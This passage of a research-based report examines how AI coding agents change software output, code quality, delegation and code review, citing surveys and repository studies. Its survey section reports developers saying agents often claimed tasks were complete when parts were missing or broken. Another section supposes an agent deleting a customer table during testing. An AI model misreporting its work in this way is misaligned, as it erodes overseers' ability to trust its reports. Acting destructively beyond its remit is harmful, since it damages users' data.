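Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper limit on time saved, because some of the estimated work may be code that nobody would have written by hand. A day with 30 hours of estimated work therefore doesn't mean that AI saved 22 hours. The estimates are also rough. For the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

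### Why pull requests can double without twice the software

The company that doubled its output is unusual even when judged by pull requests alone. *AI productivity gains are 10%, not 10x*, from DX, which sells measurement tools to engineering teams, reports that AI use rose by an average of 65% in a sample drawn from 400 companies between November 2024 and February 2026, while the number of pull requests rose by less than 8%. Most companies don't have an unlimited AI budget or as much new code. Jellyfish suggests that many also limit AI to low-risk work such as bug backlogs.

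Studies of finished work measure a later stage than pull requests, and Chen and Stratton found that resolved issues rose much less than pull requests did. The weak-link formula from the previous section illustrates how large the difference might be. With the values that Demirer and colleagues fitted to GitHub data, a 2.09-fold rise in pull requests leads to about 26% more releases, and a 1.46-fold rise to about 17% more. These figures are not predictions, because the fitted values come from autocomplete and assume that human effort at the later stages stays the same. They do show that a company could double its pull requests while its customers saw only a modest increase in new software.

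The company also relied on automated reviews and silent approvals, so the number of merged pull requests could grow faster than people's capacity to read them carefully. Other firms may still require a careful human review of every change. Whether useful output grew as much as merged pull requests depends on how well the automated reviewers catch the faults that people used to catch. He and colleagues had no access to the company's issue tracker or release records, so they couldn't count how many features reached customers or how many reported bugs the company fixed.

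## Defects, security and upkeep in repository records

A repository keeps every version of its code, so researchers can see what happened to a change after the project merged it. Suppose an agent repaired an export button in March. In September, researchers can check the history to see whether anyone has reverted the repair, rewritten its lines or fixed a bug in them. They can also compare the code before and after the repair with a static analyser, a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it.

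| Count | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Static-analysis warnings | Patterns that often cause trouble, such as an undefined variable | Code that follows every rule but does the wrong thing |
| Complexity | Branches and nesting that make code hard to follow | Whether anyone will need to change that code |
| Duplication | Repeated blocks of code | The same logic written in a different way |
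| Rewritten lines | Later edits and deletions | The reason for the edit, which may be a new feature |
| Known vulnerabilities | Outside packages with published security flaws | Flaws that nobody has published |
| Reverts | Changes that undo an earlier one | Faults that someone repaired with new code |
| Follow-up fixes | Later changes that repair a fault | Faults that nobody has found |

### Cursor in open-source projects

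The main evidence that AI tools leave projects with more complicated code comes from *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025). The researchers searched GitHub for Cursor settings files and used the date of a project's first such file as its adoption date. They found 806 projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025.

Projects that take up a new tool may already be growing faster than others. The researchers therefore matched each adopter with up to three projects in the same programming language that had never adopted Cursor but seemed equally likely to, judging by their age and activity over the previous months. This produced 1,380 comparison projects. A difference-in-differences model then estimated how each adopter would have developed without Cursor.

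In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines as predicted and made 55% more commits. In the second month, commits were still about 14% above the prediction. After that, neither measure was significantly above it. Warnings and complexity stayed high, averaging 30% and 42% above the prediction. Duplication rose by 7%, which could be due to chance. However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites another study that found more redundant code in agents' work than in people's.

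Much of the increase came from having more code. When He and colleagues used a second statistical model to account for each project's growth, Cursor had no separate effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in projects that had grown similarly.

The second model also estimated how complexity affects later work. If complexity doubles, the number of lines a project adds in the next month changes by a factor of

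2^(−0.718) ≈ 0.61,

a fall of about 39%. (The paper gives 64.5%, which is how many more lines the simpler project would add.) Complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the boost from Cursor, so it can't be the whole reason the speed gain disappeared. The researchers suspect that many developers tried Cursor enthusiastically, became frustrated and gave it up. Output did stay higher in months when someone edited the Cursor settings, though people may also be more likely to edit settings in busy months.

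Half of the projects had three or fewer contributors, and the data end in August 2025. Some comparison projects probably used Copilot or ChatGPT, so the study measures the effect of adding Cursor to whatever tools developers already had.

### Which pull requests projects accept

Many coding agents sign their pull requests, which lets researchers follow individual changes. The largest collection, AIDev, contains 932,791 pull requests that five agents opened on GitHub up to August 2025. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) used the part of AIDev covering projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), along with a sample of human pull requests from the same period.

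| Author | Pull requests | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% |
| People | 4,027 | 76% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% |

These shares don't rank the agents by skill, because they also depend on when each agent's pull requests were opened and which ones were sampled. Codex users normally looked at the result before opening a pull request, so many failed attempts never entered the data. Copilot's agent opened a draft for the engineer to judge, so a failed attempt counted as a rejection. In a different sample, studied by Watanabe and colleagues and cited by He and colleagues, projects merged 83.8% of 567 Claude Code pull requests, compared with 59% in the table.

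Acceptance also depends on the project. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make software run faster. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of these attempts, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Some projects may attract better submissions, and others don't want code from agents.

The rejection rate for agent pull requests can't be treated as an error rate, because the reasons for rejection are often unclear. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected agent pull requests by hand. About 36% had visible technical problems, such as failing tests, and 31% were rejected for process reasons, such as duplicating another change or becoming inactive. The other 33% had too little evidence to classify. In the sample used by *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), 67.9% of rejected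 pull requests had no clear feedback.

Newer samples may also leave out the least welcoming projects. Agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month by June 2026, according to GitHub figures in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for, and OpenAI's Codex project accepts no outside code. GitHub now lets projects turn pull requests off, and those that do disappear from later studies. The average acceptance rate could then rise even if the agents didn't improve.

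A benchmark avoids some of these problems by giving every model the same tasks. Cognition, which makes Devin, launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026 to grade AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In Anthropic's comparison that November, its own Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 49.1%. A change that passes the tests may therefore still not be one a maintainer would want. The score isn't comparable with the merge rates above, because engineers choose which real tasks to give an agent and can correct its work before anyone else sees it.

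### How much agent code people later rewrite

In *Will It Survive?* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab followed about 649,000 lines of code from merged pull requests in 215 projects until the end of 2025. By then, commits had changed or deleted 28% of the lines written by coding agents and 34.5% of the lines written by people, with every pull request given equal weight. The share was 38% for Devin, which works largely alone, and 24% for the agents that developers supervise more closely.

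They compared the two groups using a hazard ratio,

*HR* = *h*(agent) / *h*(human),

where *h* is the rate at which surviving lines get changed at any given time after merging. Within the same projects, the ratio was 0.83, meaning that agents' lines changed at a 17% lower rate. But when every line had equal weight, the difference was no longer significant. To see why weighting matters, suppose that one pull request adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and 99 others add ten lines each, which nobody touches. The project has rewritten 91% of the lines but the work of only one pull request in a hundred.

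Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, studied 182 projects using newer data, from May 2025 to May 2026. They also found no clear difference in how often agents' and people's lines were rewritten overall (hazard ratio 1.11, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). But agents' lines underwent corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate (interval 5% to 112%). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

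That difference is small for any one change, but it adds up with volume. If a team used to add 1,000 lines a week by hand, bug fixes would change about 27 of them within six months. If the team now adds 3,000 lines a week with agents, bug fixes would change about 120 of them, more than four times as many.

The higher rate of bug fixing is uncertain because researchers have to infer the purpose of each later commit. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, applied Xia and Miller's approach to their own data. Agents' lines needed 32% less corrective work than people's when the labels were based mainly on keywords, but 37% more when the labels came from language models. Neither result was statistically significant.

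Keywords can mislead because developers use the word "fix" loosely. One commit labelled as a fix only changed the style of 128 lines that Devin had written. On 618 commits labelled by hand, the keyword rules scored 0.38 for agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language models scored about 0.7, roughly the same as two people labelling the same commits. Xia and Miller combined rules with a language model and reported agreement of 0.94 on a check of 100 commits, so the problem with keywords doesn't overturn their result. Their data also include newer agents. Still, a second team should replicate the 49% figure before anyone treats it as settled.

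Rahman and colleagues also ran 88 versions of the survival analysis, changing how they tracked lines, weighted them and calculated uncertainty. In the 44 versions for the more closely supervised agents, mostly Copilot, agent code lasted longer than human code in 24 and a shorter time in only one. The result for Devin depended heavily on the method. In 15 of the 22 versions that compared code across projects, people seemed to rewrite Devin's code sooner than human code. Only three still showed this after the researchers accounted for lines in the same project often changing together. One pull request contained 42% of Devin's lines, so any average for Devin is fragile.

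The two teams also differ on who maintains agents' code. In Rahman's data, people made 88% of the commits that changed agents' code, while Xia and Miller found that agents made nearly half of the changes to agents' lines. Rahman's team counted commits, whereas Xia and Miller counted lines, and agents had taken on more work by the time Xia and Miller's data ended. People still made more than half of the bug fixes to agents' lines in Xia and Miller's data.

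Careful review may reduce the need to rewrite agents' code. Across 177 projects, Xia and Miller found that the rate at which agents' code was rewritten, relative to human code, was about 6% higher for every additional ten percentage points of pull requests merged without review. But the six project characteristics in their model together explained only 6% of the variation between projects, and projects that skip review may differ in many other ways.

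### Security flaws that reached real projects

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran static analysers on code before and after 302,579 commits that carried explicit signs of AI authorship. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, and 1.7% introduced a possible security problem. The commits removed slightly more maintainability problems than they added, but added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. Of all the problems tracked, 22.7% were still present in the latest versions of the projects.

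In one case, Copilot wrote code for Microsoft's open-source tool Data Formulator that inserted a table name supplied by the user into a database query. An attacker who controlled that name could have run their own commands on the database. The flaw remained for several weeks until the maintainer rewrote the code. Most warnings are less serious, and about one in seven of those the researchers checked by hand was a false alarm.

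Liu and colleagues didn't compare AI code with human code, so their figures can't show that AI made security worse. Xia and Miller did, and found that per line of source code changed, agents introduced 14% more security warnings than people in the same projects and 51% more of the most severe kind. Agents also introduced about 10% more known vulnerabilities per line changed in the files that list outside packages.

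Kraishan found the opposite in somewhat older data. Only 2.9% of agents' pull requests contained a suspicious security pattern, compared with 4.6% of people's, partly because agents were less likely to write passwords directly into the code. But Kraishan searched for simple text patterns in eight categories and did not adjust this comparison for project. Xia and Miller used a more thorough analyser, adjusted for project and file type, and covered newer agents, so their evidence is stronger. Neither study tested whether an attacker could exploit the flaws.

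Agents can also introduce problems while working on security. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) scanned 675 of these pull requests and found that 15.4% introduced at least one new warning. Projects rejected some of the pull requests, so the figure covers all proposed changes, not only merged ones.

One possible cause is that agents imitate a project's existing code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) examines this risk. If an old login function handles passwords unsafely, an agent may use it as a template for a new one, and each copy gives later agents another unsafe example to imitate.

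### Failures with a traceable cause

A few faults can be traced from the AI-written line to the repair. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, Devin added a call that used an undefined variable, "cache", so the function crashed whenever it reached that line. Liu and colleagues found that the maintainer took 42 days to fix it. In librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that didn't exist, and the fault lasted more than three weeks.

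These records show the mistake and the repair, but not how many people ran into the fault. Company outages are harder to trace. In Chen and Stratton's study, the junior engineer's account of outages doesn't include the company's name, what failed, or whether tests or release procedures should have caught it.

### Why warnings can rise while reverts don't

Repository studies can be correct in finding more warnings and complexity even though the revert rate stayed stable at the company that He and colleagues studied, because nobody has a reason to revert complicated code that works. Also, the Cursor study measured a project's total complexity, which grows with the amount of code, while a revert rate is the share of changes that are reverted.

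Revert rates also differ between agents. Kraishan found that reverts followed 6.1% of Codex's pull requests within 90 days of merging, compared with 11.5% of people's and 14.5% of Devin's. The other three agents' rates were statistically indistinguishable from people's. Kraishan counted a revert whenever a later commit to a pull request's main file mentioned one in its message, so these rates may include reverts of other changes to the same file.

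Better tools could explain part of the conflict. Most projects in the Cursor study adopted the tool between August 2024 and March 2025, while the company's records run to April 2026, after two major improvements in Claude. But Xia and Miller's data run later still and also show more bug fixes, so newer models hadn't clearly removed the problem. The type of project probably matters too. A company with paid reviewers, shared standards and automated checks can catch faults that three contributors to a hobby project would merge.

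The way researchers detect AI authorship tends to hide differences between AI and human code. *LLMVul* (2026) found explicit signs of AI in only 2.2% of 321,000 commits, even though most developers use AI tools, so much of the code that these studies count as human was probably written with AI help. Work credited to agents also commonly includes changes made by people. When Rahman and colleagues audited 325 merged pull requests attributed to agents, the agent had made all the substantive changes in 67%, a person had made some of them in 22%, and a person had made all of them in 6%. If both groups contain a mixture of AI and human work, finding no difference between the groups is weak evidence that AI and human code are equally good.

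The length of follow-up matters most when studying complexity. Ninety days is long enough to find a change that broke the export button, but a badly designed export system may not cause trouble until someone has to add a new file format two years later. Borg and colleagues tested this kind of later change directly in an experiment and found no clear slowdown, but they used one small application. No study of coding agents has yet followed a large project long enough to measure such delayed effects, because the agents have been in wide use for less than two years.

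## Which work engineers hand over and which they keep

Repository records show changes to code but not how engineers spend their time. An engineer who no longer fixes the export button by hand might instead design a better export system or read the agent's code. Most of the evidence on this comes from surveys. The trials described earlier showed that engineers can badly misjudge their own speed, but engineers can report more reliably what they delegate and how the work feels.

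### When maintainers got Copilot free

The largest study of behaviour covers autocomplete, so it is now history. When GitHub began selling Copilot in June 2022, it gave the tool free to developers who maintained its most popular open-source projects. Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, compared developers just inside the cut-off for this offer with those just outside it. GitHub kept its ranking formula secret, so developers couldn't easily push themselves over the line, and the two groups should have been alike in other ways. The researchers fitted the equation

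*y* = β₀ + β₁*E* + β₂*R* + β₃*ER* + ε,

where *y* is the share of a developer's GitHub activity that went on one type of work, *R* is the distance of their best-ranked project from the cut-off, and *E* is 1 if they qualified and 0 if not. The jump at the cut-off, β₁, is the estimated effect of free access.

Among developers with free access, coding rose by 5.4 percentage points, from about 44% of activity. Project management, which here includes handling issues, planning and reviewing other people's pull requests, fell by 10 points, from about 40%. These developers added more code directly to projects, opened slightly fewer pull requests and reviewed fewer. They also tried more programming languages and worked in more new repositories with far fewer collaborators.

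The shift is too large to attribute easily to Copilot alone. About 10% of developers just outside the cut-off ever used the tool, compared with 16% of those just inside. Even if every user inside the cut-off had gone from an average 40% share of project management to none, the group's share would have fallen by only about 6.5 percentage points. Copilot's users may have had unusually heavy management duties, or the groups may have differed in some way that the researchers missed. The researchers also found the shift using difference-in-differences and matching, so its direction is better supported than its size. GitHub helped to fund the work, and two of the five researchers worked for GitHub or Microsoft.

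More coding doesn't necessarily mean more creative work, and it can come with more coordination. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review, draws on a study of 1.1 million commits to conclude that projects using AI moved towards small improvements rather than major new capabilities. *How Developers Discuss Generative AI* (2026) cites research by Song and colleagues that measured a 5.9% rise in code contributions to open-source projects and an 8% rise in the time people spent coordinating them.

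This may be because individual maintainers are happy to swap management for coding even though their projects need both. Hoffmann's team modelled a developer who divides a limited amount of effort between coding and management. When coding takes less effort, the developer does more of it, but cuts back on management only if the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1. The results imply that it was, but the GitHub records described earlier implied an elasticity of about 0.25 in the production of finished software.

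Since agents arrived, engineers seem to have shifted from writing code towards reviewing it. Among Jellyfish's customers, less labour went into coding and more into review after firms adopted agents. Autocomplete had made writing code easier, so engineers wrote more of it themselves, whereas agents write code that engineers then have to check.

### The week that engineers wanted

*Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline from before today's agents. In June and July 2024 the researchers, most of whom worked at Microsoft, asked Microsoft developers in India and the United States how they had spent the previous week and how they would ideally spend it. They received 484 complete responses, 8% of the number invited. None of the respondents managed other people. A security campaign was under way at the time, which may have made the weeks they described unusual.

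Developers spent about 12% of a typical week on meetings and other communication, 11% on coding, 9% on debugging, 6% on designing new systems and 5% on review. Ideally, they would spend about 20% of the week on coding and 15% on design. They wanted fewer meetings, support tickets and security chores, and somewhat more time for review, though those who most exceeded their ideal review time tended to be less satisfied with their week.

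The survey also asked which tasks developers would most like to automate, and 242 people answered. Documentation came up 82 times, setting up and maintaining a development environment 66 times, tests 60 times, and pull requests and review 25 times. The researchers sorted the answers into 18 categories, none of which was writing new features or designing systems. Coding agents help with documentation and tests, but they are mainly used for the coding that these developers had wanted to do more of.

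### Choosing what to delegate

Delegating a task saves time only if describing it and checking the result take less time than doing it:

*s* + *c* < *t*,

where *s* is the time to specify the task, *c* the time to check and correct the result, and *t* the time to do it by hand. For example, a ten-minute fix that takes five minutes to describe and eight to check isn't worth delegating. Twelve similar forms that would take three hours by hand probably are, if one description covers all of them.

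Engineers at Anthropic described much the same reasoning. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. They handed over tasks that were self-contained, low-stakes or dull, and especially those whose results were easy to verify. One usually didn't use Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes. Others found that explaining what they knew about their team's code took longer than doing the work. On average, they estimated that they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves.

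The Anthropic engineers surveyed generally kept high-level design and decisions that depended on taste or on knowing the organisation. Their company sells Claude and their answers weren't anonymous, so they may have exaggerated its benefits. Even so, over half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. The questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, gives 0–20% as the lowest answer to a matching question about the following year. If the question about current work used the same ranges, some of these engineers may have been unable to fully delegate any of their work.

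Interviewees said the boundary between the work they hand over and the work they keep was shifting, and 200,000 transcripts of the company's Claude Code sessions support this. Between February and August 2025, the share of sessions involving design or planning rose from 1% to 10%, and the share involving new features rose from 14% to 37%. These are shares of a growing total, so they don't show how much design work people still did without Claude.

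A year later, in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who were using coding agents, half of them every day. The university researchers recruited them through social media, referrals and the survey platform Prolific, and offered each $6. The most common reason for doing a task without an agent, given by 59%, was that it would be faster or easier. But 51% also worked without one when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, which the time calculation above leaves out.

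The developers rated how independently their agents worked on a scale from 1 to 5. For testing, 53% gave a rating of 4 or 5, and for documentation 51% did. The figure was 39% for security and compliance and 34% for planning. The order is unsurprising, but the differences between activities were small compared with the differences between people. Wu and colleagues modelled each rating as

*r* = μ + *u* + *v* + ε,

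where μ is the overall average, *u* is the developer's general tendency to give agents freedom, *v* is the average difference for that activity, and ε is everything else. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in ratings and differences between activities for only 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% includes individual habits, such as trusting an agent with tests but not with documentation, as well as measurement error. A manager who wants to know what a team has handed over will therefore learn more by asking each engineer than from a general list of suitable tasks.

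Attitudes at Microsoft depended more clearly on the type of work. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 developers there how much autonomy they would accept from AI. Most accepted AI producing work under their oversight. Developers were least willing to give it autonomy in design, in work with other people and in work that defined their professional identity. Those who felt accountable for a task were less likely to let AI act on their behalf, but developers were more willing to hand over decisions when a task was demanding. Unlike Wu's survey, which covered what developers did, this one covered what they would accept, and they may allow more in practice than they say they would.

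### Permission to act

Agents also ask to do things that may never appear in a pull request, such as running a command, reading a file or connecting to an outside service. An agent could delete a customer table while testing an export button and still produce a good fix, which is all the reviewer would see.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without looking closely. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Approving a familiar, harmless command without much thought is reasonable, but 21% often approved access to passwords or other sensitive files without looking closely.

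Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Some developers may prefer to watch the agent and interrupt it, as 57% said they did. They mostly interrupted because the agent had misunderstood the task, chosen a poor approach or changed more than they had asked. Only 34% did so to stop a risky command.

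### Work that nobody would have done

Engineers also use AI for work that would otherwise not get done. Anthropic's employees estimated that this made up 27% of the work they did with Claude. Some of it was exploratory, such as trying several approaches to a problem at once, but much of it was more routine, including documentation, tests, dashboards and small repairs. AI can therefore increase the total amount of routine work, even if engineers do less of it by hand.

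Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, found a similar mixture at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, sells AI coding products and employs several of the researchers. They analysed a company survey of 412 employees from mid-2026, including 184 in technical roles who evaluated at least one of two coding agents. Of the 74 usable answers about the agent's main value, 31% mentioned speed on usual tasks, 30% mentioned work in unfamiliar code, subjects or technologies, and 24% mentioned exploration and a wider range of tasks worth attempting.

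In 89% of the evaluations that covered the previous week's use, respondents had used the agent for something besides writing code, including brainstorming (49%) and planning (39%). Engineers therefore hand over some of the thinking as well as the typing, although they still choose which of the agent's ideas to use. The value of this extra work is uncertain. When asked what the week's tasks had produced, 59% chose experiments and learning that had not yet brought tangible value.

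Agarwal and colleagues also examined five weeks of records for 404 JetBrains engineers. They measured how many tokens, the small units of text that providers count, engineers and agents exchanged with the models. In weeks when engineers used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Up to about two-fifths of all token use did not vary with the week's commits. Some of that probably went to research and planning and some to failed attempts, but token counts can't separate them. As in Wu's survey, much depended on the individual engineer, and the heaviest users were largely the same from week to week.

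### Less work, but more tiring

Most people who use agents say they benefit from them. In Wu's survey, 83% said that agents reduced their workload, 72% that agents reduced the mental effort of tasks, and 72% that agents made coding more enjoyable. But 59% said it was very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written. Almost as many said the same of keeping track of changes across files and sessions, and of not knowing whether the output was correct and complete. Half of the respondents reported both a lighter workload and high demands from at least five of the ten supervision activities on the questionnaire.

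About a quarter of respondents said they enjoyed coding more with agents but also found it less satisfying. These answers are compatible. Suppose an agent replaces two hours of steady coding with 40 minutes of close reading. The engineer has less to do, but loses the easy stretches between hard decisions.

Forty-one percent of developers said agents often reported a task as complete when parts were missing or broken, and 39% said they often received plausible but incorrect output. An engineer who has been misled a few times has to check even accurate reports. Half of the developers said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Of those who answered a question about what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, 66% wanted more reliable work, and 59% wanted to see what the agent was doing, limit what it could do or undo its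 mistakes.

At JetBrains, 51% of technical users said agents lowered their cognitive load and 31% said agents raised it. Their answers were almost unrelated to how many hours they thought they had saved. One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired".

Both surveys probably make agents look better than a survey of all engineers would. Wu and colleagues included only current users, so they missed anyone who had tried agents and given up. They also discarded about two-thirds of the submissions, mostly because people answered too quickly, and may have lost some honest answers along with the careless or automated ones. At JetBrains, only 3% of respondents used none of the AI tools the company paid for.

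### Routine removed or routine replaced

An optimist can point out that engineers choose to hand over dull, easily checked jobs, report less work and more enjoyment, and attempt things they would once have avoided. One Anthropic engineer who usually worked on servers built a complex user interface that impressed the company's designers. If agents keep taking on chores, engineers will have more time for design, as the Microsoft developers wanted in 2024.

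Extra review could easily use up the time engineers save on coding. Chen and Stratton found that coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4% after firms adopted agents. Applied to a 40-hour week divided as in *Time Warp*, those changes would save an engineer about an hour of coding and add about 50 minutes of review. This is only an illustration, because the two studies covered different companies and defined the activities differently. Even an engineer who stopped coding altogether would free less than four and a half hours of the *Time Warp* week.

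The new work is only partly routine. Clicking through an agent's requests for permission is repetitive, but checking unfamiliar code carefully requires judgement, and engineers find it hard. The checking isn't creative work, since the agent has already made most of the choices. One Anthropic employee estimated that over 70% of their work had shifted to reviewing and revising code rather than writing it.

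The evidence on how engineers feel about agents favors the optimist, while the evidence on how their time has changed favors the pessimist. Neither shows that engineers as a whole now spend more of the week on design. That would require recording the same people's weeks before and after they started using agents, which none of these surveys did. The surveys also covered only people who develop software, and the balance could be different for civil engineers, who can't test a bridge in minutes as a programmer can test code.

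### Juniors, seniors and managers

When developers got Copilot free, they shifted from project management to coding, and less established developers shifted more. Hoffmann and colleagues split their sample in half on each of four rough measures of ability, including followers and years on GitHub, and found a larger shift in the lower half every time. This doesn't show that those developers became better programmers, and having few followers is weak evidence of low ability.

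With agents, juniors can attempt larger projects, but they may not recognise a bad solution. A senior engineer at Anthropic said the tools were making junior colleagues more productive and bolder. A security engineer there said Claude had proposed something clever but dangerous, as a talented junior might, and thought it took experience to see the problem. Another senior engineer mostly used Claude where they already knew what a correct answer should look like, having learned to program without AI. This engineer thought someone earlier in their career would have to make a deliberate effort to keep learning.

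Senior engineers worry about their own skills too. Some at Anthropic missed what they used to pick up by accident while debugging, such as how the rest of a system worked. That fits Shen and Tamkin's experiment on learning a new library. One employee worried more about losing the skills needed to supervise Claude than about being able to write code unaided. A few solved some problems without Claude to stay in practice. Others thought their old skills would return if needed, or that they would never need them.

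Employees took many of their questions to Claude first. One senior engineer was sad that juniors came to them less often, but accepted that the juniors now got better answers and learned faster. About half of those interviewed said collaboration in their team hadn't changed.

Managers' large gains at the company that set out to double its output suggest that they may find it easier to return to coding with AI. In a preliminary survey, *Exploring the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Software Development* (2025), managers and executives were more likely than engineers to use AI for project management and for drafting internal technical documents.

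But team leads also receive more of what others generate with AI. At JetBrains, 73% of team leads had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, compared with 50% of other staff. Respondents overall spent an average of 1.6 hours a week dealing with such material. Team leads reported no greater benefit from it than their colleagues did.

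## What reviewers report

The fullest account of how reviewers experience work produced with AI is a study Newman and colleagues published in November 2026. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, then surveyed 2,590 others there between 29 July and 21 August. The paper doesn't name the company, but all four researchers were working at Microsoft.

### Who answered

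The interviews and the survey reached different people. For most of the interviews, the researchers approached the developers who had recently commented on the most pull requests in two very large repositories, and they added several others who used AI to review code. For the survey, they emailed a random sample of 28,130 people who had commented on a pull request in the previous six weeks, and 9% responded.

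Each respondent saw one of two versions of the questionnaire, one about problems and remedies and the other about reviewing with AI. Only people who had worked before AI-assisted coding answered questions comparing the two periods, and most of those questions received between 242 and 322 responses. With 322 responses, a figure such as 71% has a margin of error of about five percentage points from chance alone.

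The low response rate could matter more. Over the previous six weeks, 62% of respondents had found it difficult to keep up with the volume and pace of review, while 18% disagreed. Suppose people who were struggling were *k* times as likely to respond as everyone else. If *q* is the share of respondents who were struggling, the true share is

*p* = *q* / [*q* + *k*(1 − *q*)].

The true share would be about 45% if struggling reviewers were twice as likely as others to respond, and about 77% if they were half as likely because they were too busy. The survey is therefore better evidence that the problem is widespread than of its exact extent.

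### More attention to design

In the survey, 71% of respondents agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. More than half (56%) said they now spent more effort checking that a pull request addressed the right problem, while 15% disagreed. A reviewer of the export fix, for example, might spend less time on a badly named variable and more on whether customers need such a large file.

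Interviewees gave two main reasons for focusing on larger questions when they review code. AI tools remove many small faults before a person looks at the code, which leaves reviewers free to think about the design. There is also too much code to read every line closely, so some reviewers concentrate on the larger questions instead.

Some design work has also moved into review from earlier stages. In the survey, 44% said authors discussed design with them in advance less than before, and 20% disagreed. An agent can build a prototype so quickly that an author may skip the conversation and submit a finished design. Replacing a bad design takes less work than it used to, since an agent can rewrite the code, but the reviewer may be the first person to question the design.

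Criticism may have become a little easier to give. About 31% of reviewers said authors took comments less personally, and 12% disagreed. Authors may feel less attached to code that a model wrote, and a reviewer who used AI can attribute the criticism to the AI.

### Why reviews have become harder

The survey asked how often reviewers ran into various problems and whether each had become more or less common since authors began using AI.

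| Problem | At least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to be faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| A poor explanation cost the reviewer extra time | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| The code looked right but was subtly wrong | 27% | 40% | 26% |
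| The author could not explain a change when asked | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Code authors who can't explain their changes are among the problems that have grown most. Nearly half of the respondents met them more often than before, although this is still a minority experience.

Such authors make review harder. When one interviewee asked why a change worked as it did, authors would reply that the AI had done it that way and they had left it. Another found that authors passed review comments straight to their agents, so the reviewer ended up coaching the agent. Reviewers also used to read a trusted colleague's work less closely, but a colleague's record is a poor guide to code the colleague may not have read. One interviewee now reviews every pull request as closely as they once reviewed only an intern's.

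In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) use the term "reviewability debt" for the extra work reviewers take on when code arrives without a reason for the change, evidence that it works or a commitment to maintain it. Even a correct change can be hard to review without these. They surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, many of them recruited through open-source projects, and 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common. Respondents generally didn't reject code just because AI had written it, but they wanted to see that a person understood it and would take responsibility for it.

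Subtly wrong code is harder to notice than a missing explanation. One of Newman's interviewees described an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but damaged the way most people viewed their email, which the team realised only after merging it. A reviewer who checked only whether the original problem was fixed would have approved the change, because spotting the side effect required knowing the rest of the product.

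Reviewers feel pressure from authors waiting for approval and from managers who expect AI to speed everything up. One interviewee mentioned a target of merging three pull requests a week. Under such a target, authors get credit for merging a change, but reviewers get none for finding a reason to stop it.

### What did not get worse

Descriptions of pull requests have improved. 47% of respondents said that descriptions lacked necessary context less often than before, while 20% said this happened more often. That fits Awan's finding that agents led to longer descriptions. It is also compatible with reviewers spending extra time on poorly explained changes, because a model can describe what it changed without having been told why the team wanted it. Interviewees complained of descriptions that covered the change but not the reason for it.

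Respondents reported no clear change in how often pull requests lacked evidence of adequate testing, with 34% saying it happened more often and 34% less often. Interviewees thought that AI had produced more tests but that some were empty or checked only what the code already did. Respondents also reported no clear change in how often code broke a project's conventions, authors missed faults they should have caught, or pull requests were merged without a review the respondent had wanted to give.

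On several questions about authors' behaviour, the survey contradicts the interviews. Interviewees complained of repeated mistakes, ignored comments and a lack of respect for their time. Survey respondents reported all three less often than before:

- 32% saw the same mistakes across pull requests less often, and 24% more often.
- 31% received responses that failed to address their comments less often, and 24% more often.
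- 31% felt that authors disrespected their time less often, and 22% more often.

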